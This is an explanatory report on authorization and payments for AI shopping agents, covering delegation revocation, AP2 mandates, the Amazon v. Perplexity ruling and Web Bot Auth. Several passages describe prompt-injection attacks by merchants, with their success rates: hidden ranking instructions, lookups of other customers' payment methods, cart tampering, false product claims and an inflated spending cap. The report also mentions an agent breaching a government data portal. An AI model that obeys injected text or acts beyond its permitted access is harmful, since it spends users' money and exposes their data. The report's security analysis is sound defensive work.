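Zhu and Wang proved that, under stated assumptions, their protocol stays within the budget, and tested it by crashing two communicating processes at awkward moments. Their checks also caught a deliberately faulty version that returned the money after a timeout. They did not test the protocol with real agents or payment services. One assumption is that a gateway handles every purchase, enforces the maximum charge, and reports outcomes correctly. A retailer can run such a gateway for its own agents, but it can't make an unfamiliar supplier provide a trustworthy record of late orders.

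### Revoking a chain

A token that can be verified offline is harder to revoke. If Maria cancels her permission at noon and the supplier checks only the signatures, it will keep accepting the tokens in the chain until they expire. Subramanian and Sengupta compare three ways to deal with this.

One option is to make tokens last only about five minutes. If no agent may extend the expiry time it received, every token further down the chain stops working within about five minutes of Maria's decision. The drawback is that agents have to keep renewing their tokens.

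Another way to support revocation is for each token to refer to its parent. Before accepting the stock checker's token, the supplier checks that this token, the search agent's token, and the purchasing agent's token are all still valid. Revoking any of them also invalidates every token derived from it. But the checks take longer as the chain grows, and the supplier must be able to reach whoever records which tokens are valid.

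The third uses a cryptographic accumulator, a short published value that represents all valid tokens. Each token carries evidence that it is included, which stops working once someone removes the token and publishes a new value. The supplier needs only the current value, but Subramanian and Sengupta warn that the cryptography is complex to manage. They think an online check is usually worth the delay.

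Another option is to use a macaroon with a restriction that requires outside proof. The purchasing agent could require each request to include a recent statement from the retailer's revocation service. The agent making the request would supply the statement, so the supplier wouldn't have to contact the service.

*Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) describes a system at Huawei that avoids the problem by keeping all delegations in a central graph instead of putting the permission in the token. At each request, the system checks whether a valid path leads from the user to the agent. If Maria deletes her link to the purchasing agent, the search agent and the stock checker lose access at the next request. But because every service has to consult the same graph, the system fits a single company better than a group of strangers.

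Sometimes an agent should keep its access after a revocation. If Maria and her colleague Ben both delegated work to the same search agent, Maria revoking her delegation shouldn't stop Ben's work. Zhou and Zhang describe VERA, a system that removes one delegation link at a time and keeps an agent authorized while at least one independent path to it is valid. The supplier then has to know whose task each request belongs to, or the search agent could finish Maria's search using Ben's permission.

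None of these methods recalls an order that the supplier has already accepted. Maria has to cancel that separately.

### Agents with no common administrator

A single broker works when one company owns all the agents. Three other designs are meant for agents with different owners, and they differ most in whom everyone has to trust.

*SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025), developed at Northeastern University, replaces the common administrator with a common registry called the Provider. People prove their identity to the Provider and register their agents there. Each owner sets a contact policy listing which agents may contact theirs, and uploads a supply of one-time keys. If the supplier's sales agent wants to contact Maria's agent, the Provider checks her policy and gives the sales agent one of her keys. The two agents use the key to establish a shared secret, and Maria's agent then issues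 a token with an expiry time and a maximum number of requests. After that, they communicate directly.

If Maria's policy allows the sales agent ten keys and each token is good for 50 requests, a hijacked sales agent can send her agent at most 500 requests unless she allows more. Copying a token to other agents doesn't raise that limit, because Maria's agent counts the requests. Maria can block the sales agent or deactivate her own agent, but she can't deactivate anyone else's. If she blocks an agent at the Provider, it can't get new keys, but any token it already has may still work until it expires or its requests run out.

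SAGA mainly controls who may contact whom. If the sales agent is allowed to talk to Maria's agent and sends it hidden instructions, the contact policy doesn't limit what her agent does next. Syros and colleagues also assume that the Provider follows the rules, though it may try to learn from the traffic. A dishonest Provider could ignore contact policies, because it is both the registry and what *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (2026) calls the "access control engine".

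AIP has no central registry. A long-lived agent's identity is tied to its operator's domain, which hosts a document containing the agent's public key. A short-lived agent uses its public key as its identity, and the agent that created it vouches for it. Permissions are carried in a Biscuit token, whose first block sets how many times others may delegate them further. Each agent that delegates adds a signed block with the new limits and the reason for the delegation.

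Prakash argues that a signature on the identity document reveals tampering even if an attacker takes over the domain. This is true only if the verifier already knows the agent's key. An attacker who controls the domain can publish a new key and sign a new document with it, and a supplier that has never dealt with the agent would not detect the change.

Prakash reports that AIP rejected all 600 attacks in his tests. He repeated six kinds of attack 100 times each, but the repetitions add little because the same code returns the same result for the same kind of token. Ordinary signed tokens stopped four of the six kinds. The other two broke AIP's own rules on the number of delegations and the stated reason. The speed results are more informative. A complete delegation with two calls to Gemini 2.5 Flash took about 2.7 seconds, of which AIP accounted for 2.4 milliseconds. Each delegation added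 340 to 380 bytes to the token. All the tests ran on one machine, so the times exclude delays between companies.

The first version of AIP has no working revocation system and relies instead on tokens that last less than an hour. That may be acceptable for an agent running a search but not for one that can spend money.

Subramanian and Sengupta of Accenture Labs base their proposal on decentralized identifiers, which no single authority has to issue. Each identifier points to a document containing its owner's public keys. The user signs the first permission, each agent signs a narrower one for the next, and a service checks the whole chain. The signing keys stay in a separate wallet program that the model can't read. The proposal still depends on trusting either a public directory or the domain name system to link each identifier to the correct keys.

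| Design | Who anchors an agent's identity | Who can cut off an agent | What its designers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGA | The Provider, after an outside service has verified the owner | Its owner, or any owner who blocks it | Low overhead on three kinds of task, with several models and locations |
| AIP | Its operator's domain, or the agent that created it | Nobody at once; its token expires within an hour | Speed on one machine and six kinds of attack |
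| Accenture Labs proposal | A public directory or a domain | The user, or an agent above it in the chain | Nothing yet |

AIP and the Accenture Labs proposal let a supplier verify a chain of agents it has never heard of, which OAuth can't do without prior arrangements between authorization servers. But the chain has to begin with someone who has the authority to give permission. If Maria signs an approval for a payment, the bank still has to know that the signature is hers and that she may use the account. Subramanian and Sengupta therefore expect banks and similar services to have registered each user's public key beforehand. Alternatively, the companies that run the agents could pay from their own accounts and bill the user afterwards. The bank would then need no key from Maria, but she would have less control over an agent that misbehaves.

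## Signed purchase permissions: the Agent Payments Protocol

A purchase by an agent can involve a buyer, an operator, a merchant, and a payment company that have never dealt with one another. Each can lose money by trusting the wrong party. Under the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), the agent delivers signed permissions, called mandates, that the parties can check for themselves, so they don't have to rely on the agent's account of what the buyer approved.

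Google announced AP2 in September 2025 with more than 60 partners, including Mastercard, PayPal, and Coinbase, as Nicastro reported in *Google Pushes Standards for Agentic AI Commerce With AP2*. Version 0.2 followed in April 2026. Google has since donated the specification to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, where work on it continues.

There is little evidence of AP2 in live use. AP2's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that the sample agents run against simulated payment companies, and predicts that people will delegate purchases "in the near future". Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, found no complete public deployment of version 0.2 to study, so they built their own. Birch (2026), in *Trust Me, I'm an Agent*, reports that Meta says purchases through its Muse agent average more than $200, and that Visa announced live agent transactions in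 July. These reports concern agent shopping in general and don't show that AP2 works in practice.

### Buying a lamp while Maria watches

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* assumes that nobody can prevent prompt injection and treats every agent as a potential attacker. It therefore requires ordinary code, not a language model, to do all the checking. Besides the shopping agent and the merchant, it defines three roles. A credential provider, such as a digital wallet, holds the buyer's payment details. A payment processor collects the money for the merchant. A trusted surface is the screen where the buyer approves the terms, and it must not rely on a language model.

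Suppose Maria asks a shopping agent for one L40 desk lamp, for at most $50, by 18:00 on Friday. If she stays to approve the purchase, it goes like this:

1. The agent finds the lamp at the supplier for $46. The supplier signs a checkout listing the item, quantity, and total, which commits it to fill the order on those terms.
2. The agent gets Maria's payment options from her wallet and picks a card.
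3. The agent drafts two mandates. The Checkout Mandate covers what she is buying, and the Payment Mandate covers the amount, the payee, and the card.
4. The trusted surface shows Maria these terms. She approves with her fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs both mandates.
5. The wallet checks the Payment Mandate and issues a payment token.
6. The supplier compares the Checkout Mandate with the checkout it signed, then starts the payment.
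7. The processor confirms that the token belongs to this checkout and collects the money. The processor and the supplier each sign a receipt.

A hash, a short value computed from the signed checkout, ties the two mandates together:

```
h = hash(checkout signed by the supplier)

Checkout Mandate:   checkout_hash  = h
Payment Mandate:    transaction_id = h
```

If the supplier raises the total to $49 after Maria has signed, the new checkout has a different hash and matches neither mandate. For the same reason, a thief who steals the Payment Mandate can't attach it to another order.

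Maria enforces the $50 cap herself when she sees the final price; none of these checks involves it. Expiry times are optional for these mandates.

*Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* allows Maria's approval to be signed in two ways. An outside issuer can give her a credential that she can use with many agents, but suppliers and wallets then have to trust that issuer. Alternatively, the company that provides the agent can show her the terms and then sign with its own key. That signature proves only that the company vouches for her approval, so everyone who relies on it has to decide whether to trust the company.

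### Buying it after she has left

If the lamp costs $58 today, Maria can tell the agent to buy it when the price drops. She can't approve a checkout that doesn't exist yet, so she approves limits instead. AP2 calls mandates of this kind open, and those for one finished purchase closed. In simplified form, her open mandates would contain:

```
open Checkout Mandate
    item:        one L40 lamp
    merchant:    supplier.example
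    agent key:   K
    expires:     Friday 18:00

open Payment Mandate
    amount:      at most 5000 US cents
    payee:       supplier.example
    checkout:    hash of the open Checkout Mandate
    agent key:   K
    expires:     Friday 18:00
```

On Thursday the price falls to $46, and the supplier signs a checkout. This time the agent signs the closed mandates itself, using the private key that matches K. Like a sender-constrained token, the open mandates are therefore useless to a thief who doesn't have the key.

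The agent then sends the wallet both the open and closed Payment Mandates. The wallet checks the signatures, the payee, the expiry time, and that the amount, 4,600, is no more than the limit of 5,000. It would refuse a payment of $51, or one at 18:01 on Friday. It must also refuse if it doesn't recognize one of the limits. In that case, the agent can ask Maria to approve the purchase directly. AP2's own example has a $200 cap, an expiry one hour after signing, and a final price of $199.

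These checks hold even if an attacker controls everything the model writes, but they depend on who performs them. The wallet sees the amount and the payee, while the supplier checks the list of items. A dishonest supplier could add a second product, keep the total under $50, and skip its own check. The agent's software can check the list before signing if its operator has built in that step. Otherwise, the breach may be discovered only in a dispute.

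The agent could also try to buy two lamps by signing two closed mandates under the same open one. AP2 makes the ordinary code around the model responsible for preventing this. The wallet and the processor may reject duplicates but don't have to, so a dishonest operator could sometimes make a duplicate purchase that a hijacked model could not. For repeat purchases, a mandate can set a total budget, but someone has to track the spending, as when several agents share a limit.

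*Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026) addressed the reuse of mandates and their use in the wrong context in version 0.1. Aviv and colleagues credit version 0.2 with defenses against both, but they also showed that an attacker could bring back the old weaknesses by directing an agent to a version 0.1 service. The service's protocol address differed from the real one by a single character, and an agent that didn't compare addresses exactly would accept it.

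### From a wish to a signed limit

The wallet can enforce the $50 cap because the open mandate contains that number. AP2 doesn't specify how an agent turns a request into a mandate, but the agent must repeat its understanding of the request to the user, who must approve it on the trusted surface. Like a notification sent to Maria's phone, this approval doesn't pass through the model, but the agent supplies the terms shown on the screen.

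Aviv and colleagues showed how a spending limit can rise before anyone signs it. A user asks for one camera at no more than $50 and leaves the agent to buy it. The merchant writes in its catalog that a $50 purchase may need authorization for up to $80, and that the payee will be chosen at checkout. The merchant's pricing tool returns a price range of $50 to $80 but no payee. The agent's software copies the range into the mandate and leaves out the payee restriction.

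A second agent is supposed to catch such differences, but a recent change to its instructions lets it accept them if the context seems to justify them. The approval screen describes the $80 limit as a margin above the expected price of $50. The user approves, and the merchant later charges $80 for the same camera. Every signature is valid, and the payment is within the signed limit.

The attack needs several weaknesses at once, and the researchers ran it on their own system, but it doesn't require the screen to hide anything. They recommend that the trusted surface show the exact maximum, make clear when anyone could receive the money, and reject a maximum above the user's limit. For the last check, the trusted surface must get that limit independently of the agent. For example, Maria could type "$50" into a field that the model can't change.

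Many requests don't include a price cap. If Maria asks for "a good lamp, not too expensive", the model has to choose the cap. It may also have to choose the lamps, because AP2's standard item limit is a list of specific products. She would then be approving product names and a price that the model picked after reading the merchants' own descriptions. A signature shows that someone approved these terms under her name, but not that she understood them or that the agent chose well.

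### What an attacker can do within the limits

In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) ran an early test on a shopping agent they built to the AP2 design with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agent ranked a product first in all ten trials when its description contained hidden instructions, and in none of ten when it didn't. In two of another ten trials, a malicious user got the agent to reveal somebody else's data. The study shows that such attacks can work, but with one shopping task and ten trials per condition, it provides little evidence of how often they would.

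Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, tested more attacks on Google's unmodified sample code for version 0.2. They used the agent meant for purchases with the user present. A dishonest merchant controlled only the text of its listings, and tried three things:

- An instruction to look up another customer's payment methods worked in 45 of 50 trials.
- An instruction to change the cart, for example by adding an item, worked in 28 of 50.
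- A false statement, such as that the cheaper product had been discontinued and a more expensive one had replaced it, worked in 66 of 90.

The test conditions behind these rates favored the attacker. The researchers reworded the first two attacks, which initially succeeded 32% and 14% of the time, over three rounds. All three results come from Google's small Flash-Lite models. The third comes from a newer model than the sample's default, and the false statement misled the default only 23.3% of the time. Across 17 Google models, the false statement worked 23.3% to 73.3% of the time. It worked in 41.1% of trials on GPT-5.5 and 1.2% on Claude Opus 5.

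No mandate covers the first attack, because the agent looks up payment methods before there is a cart to sign for. The sample wallet returned the payment methods for whatever email address the agent supplied. An ordinary check that the account belongs to the current customer would prevent this. Louck and colleagues propose replacing the email address with a single-use token tied to the customer's session. They verified the token's security rules with a model checker, a program that searches every possible state of a design. The verification covers only their addition to AP2.

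Maria could see signs of the second attack on the approval screen, such as an extra item or a higher price. With the third, she would see a real product at its listed price, with a plausible reason for choosing it. Neither team measured how often people would notice these attacks before approving the purchase.

A limit constrains a purchase only if it is in the mandate. AP2's designers argue that limits keep the worst outcome "strictly bounded", but the sample agent for users who are present leaves them empty. Using 27 models, Louck and colleagues therefore took purchases that attackers had manipulated and checked them against two limits that the sample agent for absent users does set: a list of payees and a maximum price.

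| What the attacker changed | Successful attacks | Effect of the two limits |
|---|---|---|
| Who received the money | 634 | The payee list rejected all of them |
| The price charged for the product | 534 | A cap at the requested price rejected all of them |
| An extra item, with the same total | 597 | The cap accepted all of them |
| A more expensive product | 567 | A tight cap rejected all of them, but a generous one would not |

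A named payee and a tight price cap would prevent the most damaging changes to Maria's lamp purchase. If she instead allowed any lamp up to $200 from any merchant, an attacker could sell her a $30 lamp for $200.

To catch the remaining cases, Louck and colleagues propose that the agent's software record each product and price it displays, then compare the cart with that record. This catches the extra item but not the false statement, and it rejected none of 68 purchases where the false statement had succeeded. They therefore added a rule that prompts the user to confirm when the agent picks something more expensive than the cheapest match, and this rule flagged all 68 purchases.

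The rule also interrupted all 16 legitimate requests for a more expensive product where the user had given no budget. It interrupted none of the eight with a budget, because a stated budget disables the question. The rule therefore interrupts users less often, but if Maria sets a $50 cap and a false claim moves the agent from a $31 lamp to a $49 one, she won't get a separate warning.

The researchers tried the same kind of false statement on Google's consumer assistant, outside AP2. The assistant rejected the statement in all eight trials when someone pasted it into the chat. But the most effective wordings succeeded in all 12 trials when the assistant read them on a web page, which is how shopping agents normally get merchants' text.

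Google accepted the payment-method lookup as a moderate-severity bug and assigned an engineer, but the sample code still had the problem when Louck and colleagues published in September 2026. Google was then still reviewing their reports on false statements.

The Payment Mandate has a field for fraud-risk information, which the trusted surface is supposed to collect. Aviv and colleagues found that in Google's sample code the shopping agent fills in this field, and no one checks where the values came from. A buyer with a stolen card could therefore run their own agent, report a low risk, and claim to have passed an extra identity check. The researchers propose accepting such data only if an authorized source has signed it.

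This was one of 48 threats in their catalog, eight of which they rated high in at least one type of deployment. Eight outside raters using the same scoring method reached the same severity level in 111 of 120 ratings. The scores measure an attack's severity, not its likelihood. Aviv and colleagues also warn that a formal proof of AP2 could miss many of these attacks if it covered only the signed messages and not how the agent produces them.

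### What the record settles in a dispute

If Maria disputes the $46 charge, an investigator can collect the two mandates and their receipts and run the checks that AP2 specifies. The investigator recomputes the hash from the supplier's checkout and confirms that both mandates refer to it and that each receipt matches its mandate. If Maria was absent, the investigator also checks the purchase against the limits she approved. This would expose a supplier that added an item and skipped its own check.

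How much the record helps depends on her complaint. If she says she never ordered a lamp, it shows which issuer or agent company vouched for her approval, but it can't rule out that someone else used her phone. If the supplier sent a different model, the signed checkout shows what the supplier promised, but not what it shipped. If a false claim by the supplier led the agent to choose the wrong lamp, the record may favor the supplier, because the purchase was within the limits. The mandates don't preserve the supplier's claim or the model's reasoning.

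AP2 doesn't specify how long anyone must keep these records, how an investigator obtains them, or who wins the dispute. Aviv and colleagues point out that rules requiring companies to delete personal data can destroy evidence. Years later, an investigator may also be unable to determine which signing keys the parties trusted at the time. On a marketplace, the mandate may name only the marketplace and not the seller who set the terms.

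### Card networks and liability

Merchants and card issuers have agreed, directly or through other companies, to follow a card network's rules, which determine who bears the cost of a disputed charge. AP2 has no such agreement behind it. It is meant to give networks evidence for these decisions, which the networks still make. If Maria pays by card through AP2, the network's rules still apply, and her mandate is evidence under them.

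The networks are also building records of what a customer authorized. Louck and colleagues describe Mastercard's version, Verifiable Intent, as proof that can help settle a dispute after a purchase but can't prevent a bad one. EMVCo, the standards body for card payments, is working on a way for merchants, card issuers, and networks to see what a customer authorized an agent to do, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). They don't routinely exchange this information today. A card issuer that could see Maria's $50 cap could refuse a larger charge. But if the agent spent $49 on a lamp she didn't want, the network would still need a rule for whether she, the merchant, or the agent's operator should pay.

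With separate schemes, a merchant could have to check several kinds of permission. McConvey (2026) reports that Ant International, Visa and Mastercard are trying to make their agentic protocols work together.

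## Agents on other people's websites: Amazon v. Perplexity

A customer may let an agent use her account on a website whose owner wants the agent kept out. Amazon and the AI company Perplexity are fighting over this in court. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an optional agent called the Assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. Before Comet came out in 2025, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that the company's AI products could not enter Amazon's store. Amazon repeated this after the Assistant had entered the store, and sued in November 2025. In August 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit sided with Perplexity, for now, in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (Smith, 2026).

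If Maria wants an agent to use the purchasing system at work and the person in charge of the system objects, a manager can easily settle the dispute because both of them work for the same retailer. When she shops on Amazon for herself, she and Amazon have no common manager. She can reasonably claim authority over her orders and payment details, and Amazon can claim authority over its computers.

OAuth would make the disagreement explicit, because Amazon's authorization server could refuse a token to any client Amazon didn't want. The Assistant doesn't need a token because it works in a browser where Maria has already logged in, and Amazon's servers give that browser whatever they would give her.

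### How the Assistant shops

Comet runs on the user's own computer, as Chrome does. Suppose Maria asks the Assistant to find a desk lamp:

1. Comet requests a page from Amazon's servers and displays it.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot of the page and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. Perplexity's servers send back an instruction, such as which link to follow.
4. The Assistant follows the link in Comet, which requests the next page from Amazon.

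Perplexity's servers therefore choose the steps, but every request that reaches Amazon comes from Maria's computer. Judge Milan Smith, who wrote the opinion, took his clearest account of this from the *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), by the digital rights group EFF, Mozilla and three other organizations, which states that "Perplexity's servers never directly access Amazon's servers." Amazon's expert had conceded the point in the lower court, according to PPC Land's *Why Amazon's $69 billion ad business hangs on a browser lawsuit*.

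### What the anti-hacking law requires

Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal anti-hacking law from the 1980s that is mainly criminal but also lets companies sue. Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer (practically any computer that is online) without authorization or beyond the authorization it had, that it obtained information that way, and that the loss came to at least $5,000 within a year.

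In March 2026 District Judge Maxine Chesney found that Amazon would probably succeed, though she had indicated at the hearing that it was a close call. In her view Perplexity entered customers' accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". She counted as loss the hours Amazon's employees had spent building tools to detect and block Comet. She issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues, to keep the Assistant out of the store. Perplexity said it would lose its lead in AI shopping, but Chesney answered that people could still use Comet on other websites, as Courthouse News reported. The Ninth Circuit suspended her order while it considered the appeal.

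Chesney's written order was short. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, recalls having called it "a shockingly poor effort" to apply the CFAA to agents. But the order stated the conflict clearly. Maria had given permission, but Amazon had refused it, and Chesney treated Amazon's refusal as decisive.

### Who entered the store

Amazon's argument was stronger than the outcome might suggest. Perplexity itself had written that the Assistant "behaves like an efficient human shopper". Once Maria asks for a lamp, Perplexity's servers work out where to click and what to compare. Amazon argued that these actions belong to the company whose servers direct them. An ordinary browser, by contrast, only displays the pages its user asks for.

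Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a shopper's address and payment details at checkout without anyone thinking that Apple itself has accessed the store's website. It also said that software has no intent beyond its user's instructions, and that Perplexity's computers had never contacted Amazon's.

The judges could see the case both ways. At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung said that "much of this case turns on the proper analogy" and that one could describe the user as giving Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then uses to enter Amazon's computers, according to a press report carried by Stockopedia.

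The three-judge panel, which included Tung, decided that a user such as Maria accesses Amazon's computers, with the Assistant's help. Smith started from the wording of the CFAA, which punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer. That word covers people and companies, so the Assistant, as a tool, can't itself break this law, however advanced it is. The court then had to decide whether Perplexity uses the tool to access Amazon's computers. In *Van Buren v. United States*, the Supreme Court had read "access" as entering a computer system or part of one, such as its files or databases. Perplexity receives screenshots and sends back instructions, and Smith held that these activities alone do not amount to entering.

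The lack of a direct connection between the two companies' servers can't be the whole test, though. An intruder who secretly controlled Maria's browser remotely would not connect to Amazon directly either, and a court would hardly conclude that Maria had made those visits. The Assistant differs from an intruder because she asked for its help. The opinion treats her request as important but doesn't specify how much of the shopping she has to direct herself. If she typed "buy whatever I need for the new office" and went to lunch, she would probably still count as the one who accessed Amazon under the same reasoning, even though she had chosen almost nothing.

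Smith also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favor. The rule applies here because the CFAA means the same thing in a civil suit as in a prosecution. If Perplexity violated the CFAA, its users might be guilty of conspiring with it or helping it. Smith doubted that Congress meant to expose people to prosecution for shopping with an AI browser.

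Amazon had also sued under a similar California law, which defines access more broadly and includes causing input to another computer. Smith rejected this claim in one paragraph, writing that the California law also applies only to a person who gains access or causes it, and that this person was again the user. This is the least convincing part of the opinion, because the statute covers anyone who causes a computer "to be accessed", and a server whose instructions determine the next click arguably does so.

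### The Facebook precedent

Amazon's best precedent was *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 2016. Power Ventures ran a site that showed people their contacts from several social networks on one page. It rewarded users for inviting others and caused messages to go out to their friends within Facebook. Power Ventures carried on after Facebook sent a letter ordering it to stop, and the court held it liable under the CFAA even though its users had agreed to share the promotion.

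The case clearly resembles Facebook v. Power Ventures. In both, the platform had told the company to stay out, but the company's users had consented. Smith distinguished the cases because the earlier court had focused almost entirely on authorization and had assumed without discussion that Power Ventures accessed Facebook's computers. That court's description also implied that Power Ventures had reached Facebook's servers.

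The precedent Perplexity relied on most didn't match the facts either. In *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), a district court had found that a browser extension did not access Facebook when it recorded what Facebook had already sent to users. That extension only collected data as people browsed, whereas the Assistant moves around the site.

*Power Ventures* therefore still stands, which limits Perplexity's win. When a company itself enters a website, the owner's refusal can still outweigh the customer's permission. The court never decided whether Maria's permission outweighs Amazon's refusal, because Amazon had failed at the earlier step of showing that Perplexity entered the website at all.

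### The evidence of harm

A court considering a preliminary injunction also weighs whether the plaintiff would suffer harm that money can't repair, which side would suffer more, and what serves the public. Amazon claimed two main kinds of harm, and Smith found the evidence for both weak.

Amazon's first argument was that the Assistant might not pick the best price, delivery method or product, giving customers a worse experience. Smith called this abstract and questioned how much shoppers would blame the Assistant for a disappointing purchase when they had chosen to use it.

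Amazon raised a worthwhile security argument but supported it poorly. In its October 2025 letter demanding that Perplexity stop, Amazon (2025) cited reports that attackers could hijack Comet through prompt injection. It also complained that Perplexity's terms gave the company broad rights to collect passwords and payment details while disclaiming responsibility for their security. According to Insurance Journal (2025), Perplexity said it stored credentials on the user's own computer. In court, according to Perplexity, Amazon's expert admitted that he couldn't fully reproduce the risks that researchers had described, and Perplexity said it had dealt with those risks. Only one of his examples involved a shopping website, and it wasn't Amazon's.

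The general security concern is valid, because models still follow some injected instructions and an agent in a logged-in browser can spend its user's money. But an injunction requires proof specific to Perplexity's product and Amazon's store. Smith concluded that the injunction would burden Perplexity, reduce consumers' choice and hold back a new technology, and the panel vacated it.

### What the ruling leaves open

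Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) notes that no federal appeals court had ruled on agents under the CFAA before. Smith wrote only that Amazon is unlikely to succeed on the present record, and that the court was not creating a legal regime for agents. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) finds that the decision may give AI developers some protection. Rijo's *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (2026) goes further than the opinion, saying that Amazon can't use the computer crime laws against agents that run on a shopper's own machine. The case has not gone to trial, and Perplexity may still be liable for the Assistant's actions on other grounds.

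The ruling doesn't cover an agent that contacts the website from its operator's servers, as OpenAI's Deep Research agent, which had the ShadowLeak flaw, did. Maria could give such an agent the same request and get the same lamp, but the operator's computers would visit the site, much as in *Power Ventures*. An operator's legal position may therefore depend on where its browser runs, even though this makes little difference to Maria or to the risk of the agent doing harm. Smith also left open whether different evidence could show that Perplexity controls the Assistant closely enough to be accessing Amazon's servers through it.

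The opinion doesn't affect contracts either. In a footnote, Smith wrote that Amazon may still regulate access through its terms of service for users. Maria accepted those terms when she opened her account, so Amazon could presumably close the account if she breaks them, without accusing her of a crime. The opinion doesn't address whether the terms also bind Perplexity.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the Assistant "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), and the case continues in the district court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) describes an amended complaint from September 21 that relies on contract law. In it, Amazon also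 accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something at odds with what Perplexity's own servers showed. If the disputed statement concerns how the Assistant communicates with Amazon, it could matter a great deal, because the ruling applies only to the facts before the judges.

The court's reasoning also depends on the user being entitled to access the site. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. No resource owner had given permission, so there was no customer consent to weigh against a website's refusal. Information Age (2026) reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* that the Australian government learned of the breach only in September, and that the prime minister called its direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

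### How a website recognizes an agent

Amazon can enforce its terms only if it can tell an agent's visits from a customer's. The oldest clue is the user-agent string, a line of text in which a browser describes itself to the website with every request. Chrome on a Windows computer sends something like this:

```
User-Agent: Mozilla/5.0 (Windows NT 10.0; Win64; x64)
            AppleWebKit/537.36 (KHTML, like Gecko)
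            Chrome/140.0.0.0 Safari/537.36
```

The line lists four pieces of software, most of them for historical reasons, but it doesn't prove that any of them sent the request. A program can send whatever string its developer chooses, so an agent can pass for Chrome, and an unwanted crawler can pass for a search engine's crawler.

Amazon's complaint centered on Comet's user-agent string. Perplexity had decided not to send a string that would reveal when a user had switched on the Assistant and so let Amazon block it. Amazon alleges that Comet sent the same string as Chrome, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. Amazon identified and blocked the Assistant at first. The two companies disagree about whether Perplexity then knowingly altered the string.

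Web Bot Auth is meant to replace the claim with proof. Meunier (2025) announced its first drafts on a mailing list in May 2025, and an IETF working group has since taken up the protocol. The September 2026 version, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), comes from Google and Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites. It builds on RFC 9421, an IETF standard for signing web requests.

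### One signed request

Suppose an agent whose operator controls `agent.example` wants to look at a lamp on `shop.example`. The operator has created a pair of keys and published the public one at a fixed address on its site. In simplified form, the agent's software sends this:

```
GET /lamps/L40
Host: shop.example
Signature-Agent: "https://agent.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@method" "@authority" "@path"
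                 "signature-agent");
                 created=1796126400;expires=1796126460;
                 keyid="key-7";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:(the signature):
```

The `Signature-Agent` line tells the shop where to find the operator's keys. The `Signature-Input` line lists what the operator signed: the type of request, the shop's host name, the page, and the address of the operator's site. It also names the key and gives the times between which the signature is valid, here one minute starting at noon UTC on December 1, 2026. The shop then checks the request as follows:

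1. It downloads the list of public keys from `agent.example`, or uses a recent copy, and finds `key-7`.
2. It rebuilds the signed text from the request that actually arrived: `GET`, `shop.example`, `/lamps/L40` and the rest.
3. It checks the signature against that text with the public key.
4. It checks that the current time falls within the minute.

A copied signature, like a copied DPoP proof, fails at any other address and soon expires. If the operator had signed only the host name, the copy would work for any page on the site until it expired. The request above has no one-time identifier, so the site would accept an exact copy of it within the minute.

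The shop now knows that whoever holds the key for `agent.example` signed the request, so it can identify the agent's operator without relying on the user-agent string (see the glossary entry *Web Bot Auth*). As with the client metadata documents in MCP, control of a domain doesn't show that the operator is honest. The signature also doesn't show that Maria sent the agent or what she allowed it to buy. AP2's mandates are meant to show that. Finally, the signature offers no protection once an attacker controls the model.

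A signature grants no permission, so after checking it, the shop still has to look up what it allows this operator to do, which may be nothing. Amazon could verify Perplexity's signature and use it to block the Assistant.

Signing also works poorly for Comet. An operator can guard a private key on its own servers, but a key inside a browser on a million customers' computers wouldn't stay private for long. The simplest workaround is for Perplexity's servers to sign each request before the browser sends it, but that would involve them in every visit to Amazon and might strengthen Amazon's argument that Perplexity controls the visit.

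### Whether operators should have to identify their agents

Amazon says companies that offer to buy things from other businesses should do so openly and respect a business's decision not to take part. A spokesperson compared agents to food delivery apps, which deal with restaurants, and to online travel agencies, which deal with airlines. There are good security reasons for agents to identify themselves. If an attacker hijacks Maria's agent and Amazon can't tell it is an agent, the orders look like hers, and Amazon has less reason to question them. If Amazon knew that an agent was placing an order for an unusual amount, it could ask her to confirm on her phone. If one company's agents started misbehaving in thousands of accounts, a website that could recognize them could stop them all at once and would know which company to contact.

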